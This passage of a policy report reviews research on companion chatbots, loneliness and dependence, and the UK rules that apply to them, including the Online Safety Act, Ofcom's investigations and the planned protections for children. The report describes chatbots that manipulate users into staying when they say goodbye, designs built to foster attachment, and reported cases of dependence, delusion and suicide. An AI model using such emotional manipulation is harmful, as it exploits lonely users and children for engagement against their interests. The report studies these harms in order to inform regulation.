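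The team then ran experiments with 3,458 American adults to test whether such replies keep people talking. In the condition with the largest effect, people sent up to 16 times as many further messages as they did after an ordinary goodbye. The number of messages could still be small. For example, if ten people sent one further message between them after an ordinary goodbye, they would send 16 after the manipulative reply, or fewer than two each. In some of those messages, people might be telling the chatbot to stop.

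In a 2026 paper, De Freitas proposes that people find companion chatbots hard to leave because of what he calls caregiving system capture. People are inclined to look after anything that seems to need them, so a user may become attached to a chatbot that seems to depend on them. Children of the Digital Age compares this with the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that children in the 1990s checked constantly although it could do very little. If De Freitas is right, a chatbot could hold a child's attention without giving any useful support.

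Replies to goodbyes are an example of a dark pattern, a design that steers people into doing something they might not otherwise choose. *AI Companions* (2026), from Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, identified 276 dark patterns and 171 instances of human-like design in five of the most popular companion apps. These totals depend on how long the researchers used each app and what they counted as a separate instance. They are good evidence that such designs are common, but don't measure how much the designs affect people.

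### The evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness

The best evidence that chatbots help comes from other work by De Freitas and colleagues. AIBM cites it among early studies in which users reported less loneliness and better moods. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. In another, the companion kept reducing loneliness over a week.

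The comparison with another person is less impressive than it sounds, because the other person in an experiment like this is usually a stranger. Few people would expect a chat with a stranger to help them as much as an evening with a friend. Still, a stranger or YouTube may be the realistic alternative to a chatbot for someone alone at two in the morning.

In the government's 2026 consultation on children's lives online, some young people also said that AI tools had supported them through tough times and helped them feel more connected. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported this in its June progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). Some respondents thought chatbots could help with wellbeing because children value being able to discuss their feelings easily and without being judged. These accounts are worth taking seriously, but they come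 from people who chose to respond, and they don't show how the young people would have felt without a chatbot.

### The evidence that they create dependence

The AI Security Institute ran four-week trials with more than 3,500 participants to test what happens over a longer period. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to vary how relationship-seeking it was, meaning how hard it tried to build a bond with the user. This let them compare different levels of the same behaviour, much as a drug trial compares doses.

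People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first, but less so over the four weeks. Over the same period, signs of attachment grew, and people became more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", which can happen when people become dependent on something. A person might enjoy the evening chat a little less each week and still feel they would miss it.

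People enjoyed a moderately relationship-seeking AI most and became most attached to it, perhaps because they find a chatbot that seems very needy irritating. A rule that banned only the most extreme behaviour could therefore leave the version that creates the most attachment on the market.

The researchers found no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health after a month of use, but they also did not find that the average user had become lonelier. An average can hide opposite effects, since it would barely change if one user in ten became much lonelier and another one in ten became much less lonely.

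Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran another four-week trial in 2025, with 981 adults. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. So discussing personal matters doesn't seem to make people dependent, at least over a month.

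The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use it heavily, so lonely participants may have chosen to chat for longer. Surveys have the same problem. The trial also can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because all of them used one.

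A newer study, led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, has the same weakness. It found that the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) concludes that confiding, which normally brings people closer, has the opposite effect when the listener is an AI. That may be true, but people also tend to confide more when they are miserable, so the low wellbeing may have come first.

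The most serious harms are too rare for trials of this size to measure. The Irish Examiner's *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions, says report* covers the International AI Safety Report, a research review backed by the UK, the EU and China. The article mentions users who became strongly dependent or delusional, or took their own lives, after long interactions with chatbots, and says investigations are continuing. A trial of 1,000 people would probably miss a harm that affected one user in 50,000, but that harm would still be a grave problem for a product with millions of users.

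The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different periods. De Freitas measured relief over minutes and days, while the AI Security Institute looked for improvement over a month. A chatbot could make someone feel better every evening and still leave them just as lonely at the end of the month. It is fairly well established that chatbots give short-term relief and that people grow more attached to chatbots built to encourage attachment. The evidence that companionship use makes the average person lonelier is much weaker, because it comes largely from comparing people who chose how much to use a chatbot.

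### Do these results apply to children?

The results about the apps themselves probably carry over best from adults to children. If Talkie discourages adults from leaving, it may well do the same to a 14-year-old, unless it treats younger users differently. It is harder to predict how the 14-year-old would react.

Research with young children suggests they may be more easily influenced. Children of the Digital Age reports that Antonia Rosada and Nicole Krämer studied primary school children in Germany and found that most believed the chatbot genuinely wanted to help them. Many also trusted it to tell the truth, although they were less sure it could keep a secret. A child who believes a chatbot means well has less reason to be suspicious when it asks them to stay in the conversation.

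But the children could believe that the chatbot thinks while doubting that it feels pain. Ying Xu and colleagues found something similar in 2025 with 119 children aged four to eight, who took part in a storytelling activity with a chatbot, an adult in the room or an adult they could only hear through a speaker. The children thought the chatbot had less capacity for feelings and sensations than the adult in the room. The difference was less clear when they could only hear the adult. This suggests that children rely partly on seeing a body to judge whether something can feel, which doesn't help them much with an app that talks.

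The studies of how children understand AI involved younger children, and the four-week trials involved adults, so neither covered teenagers. A 16-year-old probably understands what a chatbot is roughly as well as an adult does. The greater risk at that age may be that the chatbot takes time away from friends. AIBM worries that AI companions will crowd out practice at real relationships, and teenagers have had less of that practice than adults. But most teenagers see their friends at school five days a week whether or not they chat to an AI, unlike adults who live alone.

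Researchers could study the effects of companion chatbots by asking children who already use one to cut down. Giving lonely children a chatbot built to make them attached would be hard to justify. The government has already run a similar trial with social media. *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026), the full consultation response published in July, reports that about 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17 spent four weeks with a 15-minute daily limit on each app, no social media apps at all, an overnight curfew, or no restriction. Teenagers generally reported better sleep and concentration, although some felt isolated or worried about missing out. A similar trial with chatbots could show whether children who use them for company feel better or worse without them.

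### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Act regulates three kinds of service: those that let users share content with each other, those that search, and those that publish pornographic images, video or audio. A chatbot that does none of these things falls outside it. Ofcom says the Act also covers a chatbot that is only one part of such a service.

Replika and ChatGPT show how this works for a companion app and a general-purpose assistant.

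| Condition for falling outside the Act | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People can interact only with the chatbot | Met in its basic form, where each user talks to their own companion | Makes no difference, because ChatGPT fails the search condition |
| It does not search several websites or databases | Met if it answers without searching the web | Not met, because it can search the web |
| It cannot generate pornographic content | Met if it can't produce explicit images, video or audio | Makes no difference, for the same reason |
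| Result | Outside the Act if it meets all three | Covered |

ChatGPT's position under the Act is fairly clear, because Ofcom counts it among AI search chatbots. Replika's position depends on its features at the time. Adding web search would bring the app under the Act, even if its conversations with lonely users stayed the same. Sexual conversation in text might not, because Ofcom's description of the pornography category mentions images, video and audio but not text.

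A chatbot sold for companionship may fall outside the Act even though a general-purpose assistant is covered. The law firm RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) concludes that many standalone chatbots fall outside the Act, but DSIT says that it already covers most of the chatbots children use most. Both can be true, because a few large assistants have most of the users. If most companionship use happens on those assistants, most of it is on services that Ofcom regulates.

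Even when the Act covers a chatbot, Ofcom doesn't have power over everything it does. Companies must deal with illegal content and with content harmful to children, such as instructions for an eating disorder. A chatbot that encourages a child to starve herself clearly raises a problem under the Act, but nightly messages about how much it will miss her would be much harder to fit into either category, even if she stopped seeing her friends because of them.

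### What Ofcom has done so far

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, which runs a companion service with AI characters. SCL reported that Ofcom was checking whether Novi had broken the rule that services allowing pornographic material must use highly effective age checks to keep children out. Before Ofcom makes a final decision that a company has failed to comply, it issues a provisional one, and the company can respond.

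The case shows that the Act's pornography rules can apply to a companion service, but their scope is narrow. A finding against Novi would concern its age checks, which the company could fix without changing how its characters treat adults. A companion service that offered friendship but no pornography wouldn't have to carry out these checks.

Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images created by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but it lacked the power to investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) gives this as an example of the gap in the law in its press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (8 December 2026).

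Ofcom is also testing chatbots itself. It named ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie in its June notice, and said its researchers would create fictional accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds and for adults. The researchers are looking at how people sign up, how the chatbots respond and engage with users, and what safety features the chatbots have. Ofcom expected to finish by the end of 2026 and publish soon afterwards. Talkie was one of the two worst apps in De Freitas's tests of how apps respond when users say goodbye, so Ofcom could check whether it puts the same pressure on a user who says she is 14.

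### What the government plans for children

The government consulted on children's lives online from March to May 2026 and received more than 116,000 responses. When the consultation began, ministers were already seeking powers through the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to act quickly on the results, according to a statement to the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Growing up in the online world*, 2026). The bill has since become law.

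The first decisions on chatbots, in June, were about sexual use. Under-18s will not be able to use chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships. They will still have access to general-purpose chatbots, but DSIT said users would have to prove they were over 18 to get sexually explicit features. These rules would apply to the romantic and sexual companion sites, but they would not help a boy who confides in a non-sexual chatbot instead of his friends.

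In July the government accepted that children's friendships with human-like chatbots "can create risks to their social and emotional development", and said that chatbots would have to include regular breaks for under-18s. Experts will advise on how long and how frequent the breaks should be. The government also promised action on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, and DSIT did not rule out banning children from some of them.

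In the government's full consultation, 80% of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of those aged 16 to 21 who answered the children's version. Among the same young people, 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. People who answer government consultations tend to care about the subject more than most, so these figures are a poor guide to the views of the whole country. But young people at seven government events also raised the problem of chatbots acting like friends or romantic partners, according to *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* (Illingworth, 2026).

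Breaks may well help a child who chats for four hours without stopping. But a child who talks to a chatbot for fifteen minutes every night might never reach the first break and could still become attached, since attachment grew over weeks in the AI Security Institute's trials. A break also creates another goodbye, so an app could use the same emotional pressure to bring the child back as soon as the break ended. A rule against manipulative goodbyes would address that pressure more directly.

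The government has not said when the breaks will start. Illingworth points out that none of the chatbot measures has a start date, whereas the ban on social media for under-16s takes effect in spring 2027. In its July response, the government promised further regulations within a year, so by about July 2027. Those regulations will define which chatbots the rules cover.

That definition will be difficult to write. If it covers only products sold as companions, it will miss the assistants that most people talk to. In *Intimate Functionality*, published by Tech Policy Press, Andrew McStay urges regulators to get the terminology right and recommends a standard that the engineering organisation IEEE published in June 2026. McStay chaired the group that wrote the standard, which applies to general-purpose AI that emulates empathy to build a relationship with the user, whether the company calls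 the product a companion, an assistant or something else. A definition like this would better fit the way people use chatbots, but regulators would have to decide when ordinary politeness becomes emulated empathy.

### Closing the gap for illegal content

The consultation DCMS announced on 8 December is about a separate change, which would bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The government took the power to do this in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and is now asking which services to include and what they should have to do. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Until then, Ofcom's three conditions still apply.

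Once the change takes effect, companies whose chatbots are currently outside the Act will have to assess the risk that their chatbots will produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and content that encourages suicide. Ofcom will be able to fine companies that fail to do this up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

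For people who use chatbots for company, the most important protection here is probably the one against encouraging suicide, since someone in despair may tell a companion app things they tell nobody else. This protection would cover adults as well as children. But it isn't illegal for a chatbot to make users feel guilty for leaving or to agree with everything they say. The planned breaks would apply only to under-18s, so neither measure would help an adult who became dependent on a companion app unless the app also produced something illegal.
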